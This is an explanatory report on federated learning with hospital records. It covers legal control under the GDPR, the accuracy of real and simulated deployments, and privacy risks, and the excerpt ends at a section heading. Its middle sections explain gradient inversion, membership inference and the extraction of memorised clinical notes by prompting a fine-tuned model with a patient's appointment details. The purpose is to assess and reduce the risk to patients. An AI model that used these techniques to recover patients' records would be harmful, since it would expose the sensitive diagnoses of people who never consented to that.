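*Federated networks and secondary uses of health data* (Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani, 2025) points out that under European law an organisation can be a controller without holding the data or having access to it. A developer that decides what to train on hospitals' records, and how, will usually be a controller, so it needs its own legal basis under the GDPR even if no record leaves a hospital.

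The hospitals may also give up some control to one another. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani describe networks in which a central committee approves users on behalf of all the members. Researchers then don't have to persuade each hospital separately, but a hospital that objects to a project may be bound by the committee's decision. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, adds that it can be hard to tell which of several joint controllers must answer a patient's request. The aggregator could be a controller or only a processor, depending on which decisions it makes.

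Many projects still have to decide what each participant gets. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* lists as open questions who owns the model, who updates and audits it, and how to compensate the sites. Hospitals have the most leverage before training starts, while they can still withhold their records. They could ask for a copy of the final weights, the right to inspect the code, a vote on new uses and a share of any income. If the project trains an adapter, they should also check that the original model's licence lets them keep using that model, because the adapter doesn't work without it.

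## How well does federated learning work in real hospitals?

Models trained by federated learning usually beat models trained at a single hospital and come close to models trained on pooled records. But most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers split up records they already had in one place. Few groups of hospitals have trained a model together while each kept its own records, and those that did put a lot of work into agreeing contracts, cleaning data and fixing software faults.

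### Two comparisons

Real deployments of federated learning often show only whether the shared model is better than one a hospital could train alone. That helps a hospital decide whether to join, but a health ministry choosing between federated learning and a central database needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by leaving the records in the hospitals. Researchers have to pool the records to measure that loss, and they might not need federated learning if the law and the hospitals allowed pooling.

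Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, collected comparisons of decentralised models with single-site models and with models trained on pooled data, from 160 studies published up to March 2024. Most of the decentralised models used federated learning, and some used related methods such as swarm learning. The decentralised models were more accurate than single-site models in 83% of comparisons, but less accurate than pooled models in 78%. The loss was often small. Where both models scored at least 0.80 out of 1 and the pooled model was ahead, its median lead was between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure. However, in up to 18% of comparisons, only the pooled model reached 0.80. This happened most with sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a model detects.

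Federated and pooled models were almost even on AUC, with pooled models scoring higher in 51% of comparisons. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A model can rank patients well and still lead to poor decisions. Suppose it gives two sick patients scores of 0.45 and 0.40, and two healthy patients 0.20 and 0.10. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. But if doctors act only on scores above 0.5, they will miss both sick patients. A hospital can sometimes fix this by choosing a cut-off that suits its own patients.

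These percentages are less reliable than the number of studies suggests. The swarm learning paper by Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues supplied 1,309 of the 8,149 comparisons, although leaving out the papers with the most comparisons generally changed the results by less than ten percentage points. Diniz and colleagues also didn't check whether researchers had tended to publish only their successes. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate meta-analysis of models that predict deaths found a similarly small gap, with an AUC of 0.81 for federated models and 0.82 for pooled ones.

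### EXAM, FeTS and MELLODDY

The best-known projects in real hospitals date from 2019 to 2022. In the EXAM study, 20 institutions on five continents trained a model to predict how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient would need in the next 24 or 72 hours. They used 16,148 cases, each with a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The study began recruiting sites in June 2020 and had made the model public by the end of October, which is very fast for an international medical project.

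*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reports an average AUC of over 0.92 for its federated model. For the 24-hour prediction, the federated model's average AUC was 16% higher than that of the single-site models when each was tested on patients from its own site, and 38% higher when they were tested on patients from all the sites. Some of the single-site models were weak because their hospitals had very few cases or mostly mild ones. The records stayed at each hospital, so there was no model trained on pooled records to compare with. The sites received the federated model but still had to validate it before using it on patients.

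The larger Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on scans of 6,314 cases at 71 sites. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons target 33% better than a model trained on public scans, and the whole tumour 23% better. This shows that the extra scans helped, but the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the project lost by leaving them in the hospitals, and it doesn't answer either of the two questions above.

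FeTS led to an open-source tool and a series of competitions. The best of six teams in the 2024 competition reached Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76 for different parts of the tumour, according to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*. A Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. Garcia-Dias and colleagues found that nobody had changed the FeTS interface since October 2023, and that the maintainers of its underlying library, OpenFL, planned to archive the library.

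MELLODDY trained on data about molecules, not patients. Ten drug companies wanted better predictions of how candidate drugs behave, but none would show its competitors its chemical library. Together their data covered more than 21 million molecules. Galtier and Meadon, who worked for Owkin, the project's coordinator, say the final results in 2022 showed that all ten companies got better predictions than their own models gave them, but they don't say how much better.

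Drug companies have continued to work this way. In 2025, AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson joined a consortium that uses software from Apheris to improve OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Apheris's customers keep their data, but they have to trust its software because, as Garcia-Dias and colleagues note, the company publishes neither a version that others can host themselves nor a peer-reviewed description of its design.

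### About one study in ten is real

Papers often use the term "federated learning" for simulations as well as real deployments. In *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, Santos and Keane (2026) want researchers to state in every abstract where their study falls on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers split one dataset into simulated hospitals. At level 2, they pool records from several real hospitals and then separate them again. Real federated learning starts at level 3, where each institution keeps its records and trains on them locally.

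The latest review to make this distinction, *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, covers 68 studies. Only six (8.8%) trained models across sites that were actually separate. Thirty-four split a dataset artificially and 32 simulated sites using the records' real origins, with some studies counted more than once. Reviews of other fields give similar figures. Santos and Keane cite 5.2% from a 2024 review, Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite ten studies out of 107, and *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* gives 13%. The definitions vary, but a fair estimate is that about one study in ten trained across separate sites.

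Simulations are useful for testing methods, and they make it easy to compare federated learning with training on pooled records. In *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*, Das, Rafiei and colleagues (2026) split a Danish registry of osteoarthritis patients into the country's five health regions. They then predicted how patients' knee pain would change during an exercise programme. With linear regression, the single-region models explained 32% of the variation on average, while the federated and pooled models both explained 34%.

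The tie with the pooled model was no accident. In linear regression, the best coefficients are

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

where X is the table of patients' answers and Y is the list of outcomes. XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over patients, so each region can calculate its own share and send only that. Adding the shares gives exactly the same coefficients as pooling the records. A neural network has no such shortcut, and averaging its weights only approximates pooled training.

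In a second, harder test, Das and colleagues split a 27-country European survey by country and predicted who was physically inactive. Accuracy was 74% for the single-country models, 78% for the federated model and 84% for the pooled one. The federated model had the highest AUC, at 0.71, compared with 0.69 for the single-country models and 0.66 for the pooled one. Whether the federated or the pooled model looks better therefore depends on which measure is reported.

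### Connected hospitals and training hospitals

The size of a network is a poor guide to how many hospitals have trained a model on it. RACOON, a German radiology network, connects all 38 German university hospitals and holds more than 14,000 prepared CT datasets, but its published federated training used 582 scans from six hospitals. CODA, in Québec, has software at eight hospitals with 1.09 million patients. It has analysed real records at three of them, but its federated learning demonstration was a simulation with American data. The BloodCounts! consortium reported a result for 25 centres by dividing up the data from a single trial, and its only live training run involved two sites.

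RACOON is still one of the most informative deployments because its researchers also tested a simpler alternative, called an *ensemble*. Each hospital trains its own model, and the group averages the models' predictions, so the hospitals need to exchange models only once. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) trained models to outline three kinds of lung damage. Federated learning outperformed single-hospital models and ensembles overall, and it usually did best when the researchers combined the shared model's predictions with those of the hospital's own model.

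The models were far from ready for use on patients. The best combination had an average overlap score of 0.47 at three of the hospitals and 0.41 at the other three. It scored 0.44 when all six trained together, so doubling the number of hospitals brought no clear gain.

Garcia-Dias and colleagues built FLIP, a platform that connected a British and a Thai institution in 2026. They used a real network but artificial X-rays generated by another AI. Training raised the average AUC from 0.958 to 0.999 in Britain and from 0.966 to 1.000 in Thailand. The researchers say these results show that the task was easy, and they present the study as a test of the system rather than of accuracy.

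In October 2025 the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centres that includes Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, launched a platform for training models across its members' records. The launch shows that rival centres can agree on rules and software, but not that the models are accurate.

| Project | Sites and data | Result against single-site models | Result against pooled records |
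|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 20 institutions, 16,148 cases | 16% better on each site's own patients | Records never pooled |
| FeTS | 71 sites, 6,314 cases | Main comparison was with a model trained on public scans | Records never pooled |
| MELLODDY | 10 drug companies, over 21 million molecules | Better for every company | Data never pooled |
| RACOON | 6 hospitals, 582 scans | Better overall | Records never pooled |
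| Danish registry (simulation) | 5 regions | 34% of variation explained, against 32% | Equal |
| European survey (simulation) | 27 countries | 78% accuracy, against 74% | 78% accuracy, against 84% |

### Where the time and money go

A group of hospitals trains at the speed of its slowest member unless it leaves that member out, and sending the model back and forth is rarely the main problem. In the FLIP test, 50 rounds took about 11 hours, and the server's own work took less than 1% of a normal round. The British machine finished its part in about 130 seconds, then waited ten minutes for the Thai machine, which had a less powerful chip.

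Preparing the records takes more work, because hospitals have to agree on what each term means, convert their records to a common format and label them in the same way. In RACOON, three hospitals outlined the lung damage by hand, while the other three corrected outlines that software had drawn. The two groups' outlines differed noticeably, and Bujotzek and colleagues partly blame the models' poor performance on instructions that were not detailed enough.

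Errors are hard to find because the researchers can't open the files. They may learn that a hospital's data are faulty only when the model does badly there. The RACOON team spent long video calls debugging software with hospital IT staff, and training runs kept crashing until the team traced some of the failures to nightly backups. An early version of one FLIP example fed the model sideways X-rays, which someone with access to the images would probably have noticed at a glance. The mistake lowered every score but didn't cause an error message.

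Contracts take time even within one country. RACOON drew up separate agreements with each hospital, plus further agreements to let the platform's engineers provide support on site. It also had the hospitals agree that model weights are not patient data. That made sharing simpler, but the premise would be wrong if someone could extract patients' details from the weights.

Once a hospital has joined FLIP, a new project needs only a database query, the training files and the hospital's approval. Joining takes much more work, including a security review and a connection to the image archive. This favours permanent networks over one-off projects, if someone maintains the software. Garcia-Dias and colleagues compared eight general-purpose training systems and judged that four were no longer viable as open-source projects. Of the 107 studies in the review they cite, 78 used custom-built software,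 which later projects may not be able to reuse.

The cost of running federated learning in hospitals is hard to estimate. Diniz and colleagues found that studies reported computing demands rarely and inconsistently. Staff time may well cost more than the computers.

### Can smaller and poorer hospitals take part?

Small hospitals have the most to gain from federated learning. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the AUC by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 for two flexible types of model, but by only 0.002 for the simpler logistic regression. The large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

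The hospitals that contribute the most records may benefit least, so they may have less reason to take part. In EXAM, though, even sites with fairly large datasets benefited.

Small hospitals also have little influence on the shared model under federated averaging, which weights each site by its number of records. The smallest Brazilian hospital, with 86 patients, would have about 0.5% of the weight. RACOON instead gave each hospital an equal weight. Equal weighting protects small hospitals, but it also gives more influence to sites with few or badly labelled scans.

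Poorer health systems can take part in federated learning, and FeTS had contributors from Nigeria, Ecuador and India, but they remain rare in the literature. *Federated Learning in Public Health* (Shah, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found few deployments in places with limited resources, where computing power and network connections were common obstacles. *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recommends federated learning for stroke care in low- and middle-income countries but doesn't test it. It also describes unreliable electricity. Hospitals need scanners to produce scans for training, and the paper reports that many low-income countries have fewer than one CT scanner per million people, compared with about 44 in Denmark.

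A hospital that joins a federated network may still get a model that works poorly for its own patients. According to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, models often do worse at hospitals whose equipment and patients differ from those in the training data. A good average can also hide poor results for one group. None of the 22 studies in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* explicitly reported a formal analysis of fairness or of results for different groups of patients. The RACOON researchers worked without demographic details, so they couldn't check whether their model did worse for women or older patients.

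One partial remedy is to use the network for testing as well as training. FLIP can send a finished model to each hospital, which tests it on local patients' data and returns only the results. A small hospital could then reject a model that fails on its patients, but it would still need enough labelled cases to detect the failure.

### Or bring the researchers to the records

The main alternative is to pool the records in a secure processing environment and let approved researchers work on them there. This is usually more convenient and produces more accurate models. Researchers can inspect the scans, correct labels and rerun a failed experiment without going through each hospital's IT department. They can also recognise a patient who has records at two hospitals. A small clinic only has to send its records and doesn't need its own graphics chips or AI engineers. Diniz and colleagues recommend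 pooling when the privacy constraints are manageable and small gains in accuracy matter, or when a model must detect rare patterns.

Hospitals give up control of their records under this arrangement. Whoever runs the environment holds a copy of everything, and a single breach could expose patients from every hospital. A hospital may also have no say in later projects that use its records. England's GP practices were in this position with the AI model Foresight. NHS England paused the training because GP leaders objected, but the practices couldn't simply cut off access to their part of the dataset.

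A hospital that uses federated learning can veto new projects unless it has signed that right away. This matters most where participants don't trust any single host, as with competing drug companies, or where the law forbids moving the records. The realistic alternative is then usually a model trained at one site, and there is fairly strong evidence that federated learning performs better. The case for federated learning is much weaker for hospitals in one country that already have a secure environment they trust. They would take on extra work and probably lose a little accuracy to keep their veto.

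Pooling and federated learning can also work together. RACOON has a secure cloud for pooled datasets alongside its hospital nodes, according to *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging*. Several countries could each pool their own hospitals' records and then use federated learning across borders. They would have to connect a few well-staffed centres instead of hundreds of hospitals, but each hospital would have to trust its national centre.

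## What can leak when the records stay where they are?

Information about a patient can leak in two ways even if their record never leaves the hospital. During federated training, a model update can reveal the records used to compute it to whoever receives it. After training, the finished model can reveal that a particular person's record was in the training data, and sometimes what the record said. This second kind of leak also occurs in models trained on pooled records, and federated learning does nothing to prevent it.

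### From an update back to a patient

*Gradient inversion* means reconstructing training data from a model update. In the simplest case it takes only division. Suppose a hospital trains a model with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a number called the *bias*:

output = w₁ × age + w₂ × smoker + b

The hospital trains it on one patient, a 70-year-old smoker, so the input is (70, 1). The *error signal* is the rate at which the error changes as the output changes. Suppose it is 0.2. Raising w₁ slightly changes the output 70 times as much as raising b by the same amount, so the gradients are

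weights: 0.2 × (70, 1) = (14, 0.2)

bias: 0.2

The aggregator receives the gradients 14, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third gives 70 and 1, the values in the patient's record. Sending new weights instead of gradients doesn't protect the record, because the aggregator can subtract the old weights to find how much each one changed. The step size multiplies all three changes equally, so it cancels when the aggregator divides them.

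With two patients, division no longer recovers the records. If the second is a 50-year-old non-smoker with an error signal of −0.1, that patient's gradients are (−5, 0) and −0.1, and the hospital sends the sums, (9, 0.2) and 0.1. Dividing these gives an age of 90 and a smoking status of 2, which match neither patient. The aggregator has three numbers but six unknowns: an age, a smoking status and an error signal for each patient. A hospital training a real network sends many more numbers, but an X-ray also contains many more unknowns. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000.

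Reconstructing records from an update is harder still when the hospital runs several local training steps before sending it. The weights change after every step, so each gradient depends on intermediate weights that the hospital never sends, and the aggregator receives only the total change. Adding more hospitals makes reconstruction harder only for someone who sees their combined update, such as another hospital that receives the averaged model. The aggregator normally receives each hospital's update separately, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

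### The dispute over realistic conditions

In a deep network, the attacker usually has to search for an image whose gradient matches that of the real image. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that this search could recover training data from a simple, shallow network. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues recovered higher-resolution images from deeper networks, and later researchers extended the attack to large batches and to several rounds of local training.

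These demonstrations have affected real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model's weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) recount this case and argue that many of the well-known attacks relied on conditions unusually favourable to the attacker. Three other re-evaluations published in 2025 reached a similar conclusion.

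Valadi and colleagues assumed a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from each hospital's update. Their main tests favoured the server, which already knew the correct label and received an update computed from a single image in a single training step. They attacked five modern image classifiers at normal resolution and recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one, Swin-T. Adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture almost entirely to noise. Attacks on three models that locate objects in photographs recovered nothing recognisable when the models were trained in the normal way.

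Small changes in a network's design greatly affected whether images leaked. Two versions of ResNet-18, an older network, differ only in whether they normalise their signals before or after each main calculation. With batches of 16 small images, one version leaked recognisable pictures and the other did not. The resistant version began to leak when it normalised with fixed averages instead of the current batch's averages. The researchers tested only one target image in each setting, so these results can't show how often an attack would succeed.

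A hospital should be careful about relying on this study. Valadi and colleagues say that common medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Five of the seven researchers also work for Scaleout Systems, a company that sells federated learning software. The researchers excluded attackers who already know what the images should look like, and that knowledge is easy to get for chest X-rays, which all look fairly similar. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used it to reconstruct medical images from updates made under normal training conditions. Their result is a warning, but some of the detail in the reconstructed images may come from the attacker's general knowledge of anatomy rather than from the patient.

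The study also excluded malicious servers, which can change the model they send out so that the updates reveal more. Hospitals can detect at least some of these changes by inspecting the model or its gradients.

Much less is known about records that aren't images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the attacks to language models. Aroua and colleagues report that a single update from a language model can expose large parts of the training text, and that the model's attention layers, which relate words to one another, are especially prone to this. Valadi and colleagues tested only image models, so their reassuring results may not apply to clinical notes, or to the Swedish project, whose model used tables of patient data with far fewer values for an attacker to recover than a photograph has.

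### Being in the dataset can give away a diagnosis

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. It works because models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. If a model gives an X-ray a 97% chance of showing pneumonia, while similar models that weren't trained on it give about 80%, the X-ray was probably in the first model's training data.

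An attacker usually needs at least part of a patient's record already to tell whether it was in a model's training data. But if the model is associated with a disease, being in that data can reveal that the patient has the disease, as Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. For example, an employer with an applicant's routine blood results could learn that the applicant has cancer if those results helped train a model for predicting how well cancer immunotherapy works. Membership in a dataset that covers a whole country's population reveals much less.

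Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient in seven clinical datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared the models trained on a given patient's records with those that weren't. On average, an attack that tries to tell whether a patient's records were used in training did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost perfect.

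An average can hide such patients. If an attack works perfectly on 10 people out of 10,000 and no better than chance on everyone else, its average AUC is 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Knolle told Physics World that privacy has little meaning if it only works on average (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*).

Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even to an attacker who knew only basic information such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using modest computing power, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. These scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals, because the X-rays used to train each model came from a different hospital than those that weren't.

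Larger models exposed more patients. On a set of skin images, the share of patients with a membership AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero in the smallest model to one in ten in the largest. The largest model was also much better at diagnosis, so choosing a smaller one to protect patients would have meant worse diagnosis.

Sometimes a developer can reduce the risk with almost no downside. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on top of three existing image models, using chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public American dataset. Some classifiers were linear and others had an extra layer of 512 units.

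| Image model and classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Membership AUC | Patients with a membership AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, extra layer | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
| DINOv2, extra layer | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, extra layer | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

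The extra layer did not meaningfully improve diagnosis, but it made many more patients identifiable as members of the training data. Shorter training also reduced the leakage. The figures for RAD-DINO may not carry over to other data, because its developers had already used CheXpert images to build it.

According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), models trained on small groups of hospital patients tend to memorise more. Aroua and colleagues cite membership AUCs near 0.9 for small language models fine-tuned on narrow data, and near 0.5 for large ones trained on huge, varied collections of text. A small hospital may therefore expose its patients less through the finished model if it joins a federated network than if it trains a model alone, although joining also requires it to send out updates.

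### Recalling one patient or predicting from patterns

A model can state a patient's diagnosis correctly without having memorised anything. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a model could reasonably suggest tuberculosis from the symptoms alone. If it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain, it may be recalling a patient from the training data.

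Researchers tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a de-identified set of American hospital records, to predict the next codes in a patient's history. Given only a patient's age, it did little better than chance at predicting infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness. Given the first 50 codes of the record, it reached AUCs between 0.72 and 0.75. This improvement does not by itself show that the model had memorised patients' records, because a good doctor would also guess better with more information. In one case the model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a sensible medical inference. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls. The researchers flagged this case for further checks, such as changing the patient's age to see whether the model still made the same prediction.

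A clearer test is to compare patients who were in the training data with similar patients who weren't. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model trained on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV. They gave the model just enough of each record to identify the patient, and checked whether it then mentioned depression. At its most accurate stage, it did so in 16.4% of attempts for depressed patients from the training data, and in 16.8% for depressed patients it had never seen. The test could have missed some memorisation, because for about a third of these patients, depression doesn't appear until after the first 1,000 entries of the record.

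Stibbe and colleagues then trained another copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so any success above chance must come from memory. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for the others, so the model had memorised a little. A model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients recovered their labels almost perfectly, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

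### Clinical notes

Models trained on doctors' notes have leaked much more. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen3.5-9B, an openly downloadable language model, after further training on 378,035 notes from American family doctors that still contained patients' names. Every patient in the training data had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, so the results are close to the worst case.

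The researchers varied how much the attacker knew. With information that might be public, such as age, occupation and number of children, the model revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. But when they prompted it with the details in an appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the practice), it reproduced text from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of attempts. Its AUC was 0.91 for revealing an abortion and 0.82 for HIV. A relative who opened the patient's email could know everything in that prompt.

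An appointment reminder contains little medical information, so the model's output probably came from memorised data about these patients rather than inference. To separate the two, the team also built comparison groups of patients outside the training data, matched by age, sex and number of notes. However, about 36% of the copied text was standard wording that wasn't sensitive, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient didn't have.

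*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem at Yale. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records, again without removing identifiers, and prompted it with parts of those records. It reproduced 3,192 identifying details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This test is less realistic than the one with appointment reminders, because an attacker would need to already have part of a patient's record.

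Removing names before training would help but might not be enough. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records, reviewers found 30 identifying details that an automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use and family relationships. Stopping training early isn't a complete solution either, because memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass over the records, while diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh.

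Doctors' habit of copying old notes into new ones may increase how much a model memorises. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a slightly altered copy of a text can add up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A hospital that deletes only identical notes would leave these altered copies in place.

Several differences could explain the contrast with the MIMIC-IV results: the model trained on notes was nearly 200 times larger, its data included names, and free text is more distinctive than a list of codes. No study has varied these one at a time. But the RACOON hospitals' agreement that model weights are not patient data would clearly be a mistake for a model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues tested.

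### Patients who stand out

People with unusual records are generally the most exposed. Knolle and colleagues looked at the most vulnerable 1% of records in each dataset. In a set of mostly normal mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared in this group almost 13 times as often as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to predict breast density and were never given the tumour findings. Among emergency patients, records from people on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes, appeared in the group more than twice as often as expected, and records from Black patients 31% more often.

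Group size is part of the explanation. A model trained on records from thousands of patients with normal lungs can learn what is typical without memorising any one record. But if only one patient in the training data has a rare lung disease, nearly everything the model learns about that disease comes from that patient. Such patients are also easier to recognise if their data leaks, because few other people fit the description. Leaving them out would protect them but make the model less useful for others with the same disease.

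Removing demographic information from a model may not solve this. Askari and Golnari found that how clearly an image revealed a patient's age, sex or race was almost unrelated to how exposed the patient was. When they erased much of this information from the image data, gaps in missed diagnoses between age groups shrank, but unusual patients still stood out and membership leakage stayed the same.

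The evidence on rare diagnoses in coded records is weaker. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with the patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two results worried them, one involving dependence on sedatives and the other a mild manic episode. But the sensitive categories the model was predicting were substance abuse and mental illness, which these diagnoses already imply, so the model may not have recalled anything about the patients.

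### When the patient comes back

Memorisation can harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model assessed a patient whose older records had helped train it, its predictions tended to shift towards the patient's earlier state of health. If the earlier X-ray was normal, the model was more likely to miss a new disease.

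The team compared models that had and hadn't trained on each patient's earlier X-rays, electrocardiograms or health records. Their outputs differed little on average, but a few differed by more than 70 percentage points. Some differences appeared in electrocardiograms taken more than 25 years after the patient's last record in the training data. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and they occurred in simulations where no doctor checked the model's answers.

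Many patients could be in this position. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. A clinic could protect returning patients by not using the model on them, but removing names from the training data makes these patients hard to find. If the developer kept a list of them and gave it to clinics, it would reveal whose records were used for training, which is what membership inference tries to discover.

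## How much privacy does added noise buy, and what does it cost?

Adding random noise can limit how much anyone learns about one patient from a statistic or a trained model, and the limit holds even against attacks not yet invented. The noise also reduces accuracy. A model trained on a million scans may lose fairly little, but noise can ruin a model trained on a small dataset or on clinical notes.

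*Differential privacy* is the mathematical form of this limit. A number called epsilon (ε), or the *privacy budget*, sets how strict the limit is. A smaller epsilon means more noise and stronger protection. The hospital or developer, not the patient, normally chooses epsilon.

### Hiding one patient in a count

Suppose a hospital tells researchers how many of its patients have HIV. Someone who already knows the status of every patient but one could work out the last patient's status from the exact count, so the hospital adds a random number to the count before sharing it.

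The noise added to counts is usually *Laplace noise*, which is most likely to be near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Its scale is the largest change one patient can make to the answer, divided by epsilon. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so an epsilon of 0.5 gives a scale of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. The hospital might answer 38 or 43. With an epsilon of 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14, so the answer could easily be 26 or 54.

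Formally, a randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Leaving out one patient's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 when epsilon is 1.

Seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds that a patient is in the data by at most the same factor, e^ε. An observer who starts with a 50% estimate can therefore raise it to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

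| Epsilon | Standard deviation of the noise in a count | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 99.97% | 97% |

Differential privacy sets an upper limit on what an attacker can learn from the inclusion of a person's record, and a real attacker may learn much less. It doesn't prevent conclusions about people in general. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who never took part.

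Repeated queries use up the privacy budget because their epsilons add up. If a researcher asks for the HIV count 20 times, and the hospital adds fresh noise with an epsilon of 0.5 each time, the total epsilon is 10 and the average of the answers has a standard deviation of only about 0.6. A hospital that wants to stay within a total of 1 can answer two such questions, or ten with an epsilon of 0.1, and must then refuse further questions.

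An advertised epsilon can be much lower than the total that builds up over repeated use. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) reports that Apple advertised a budget of 1 when it first used differential privacy, but allowed 16 per day. If the daily budgets are simply added, the total after a week is 112.

### Private training, step by step

Training a model is like answering thousands of queries, since every gradient depends on the records. The usual private version, DP-SGD, repeats these steps:

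1. Pick a random batch of records and calculate the gradient for each record separately.
2. *Clip* the gradients: shrink any that is longer than a fixed limit down to that limit.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the size of the batch.
4. Adjust the weights using this noisy average.
5. Calculate how much of the budget the training has used so far, and stop when it runs out.

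Suppose a model has one weight, and three patients have gradients of 0.4, −0.7 and 6. The third patient would dominate the update. Limiting each gradient to a size of 1 reduces the 6 to 1, and the sum falls from 5.7 to 0.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would then hide any one patient's contribution, but it would also obscure the sum. In a batch of 3,000 similar patients, the sum would be about 700, and the same noise would barely change it. This is the main reason private training works better on large datasets.

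DP-SGD normally uses Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. No finite epsilon covers its rarest values, so the definition needs a small allowance, delta (δ), added to the right-hand side of the formula. Researchers usually set delta below one divided by the number of records.

The privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the weights, unless they use the records again. A developer can therefore publish the model without foreseeing every attack on it.

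### Whose data does the guarantee cover?

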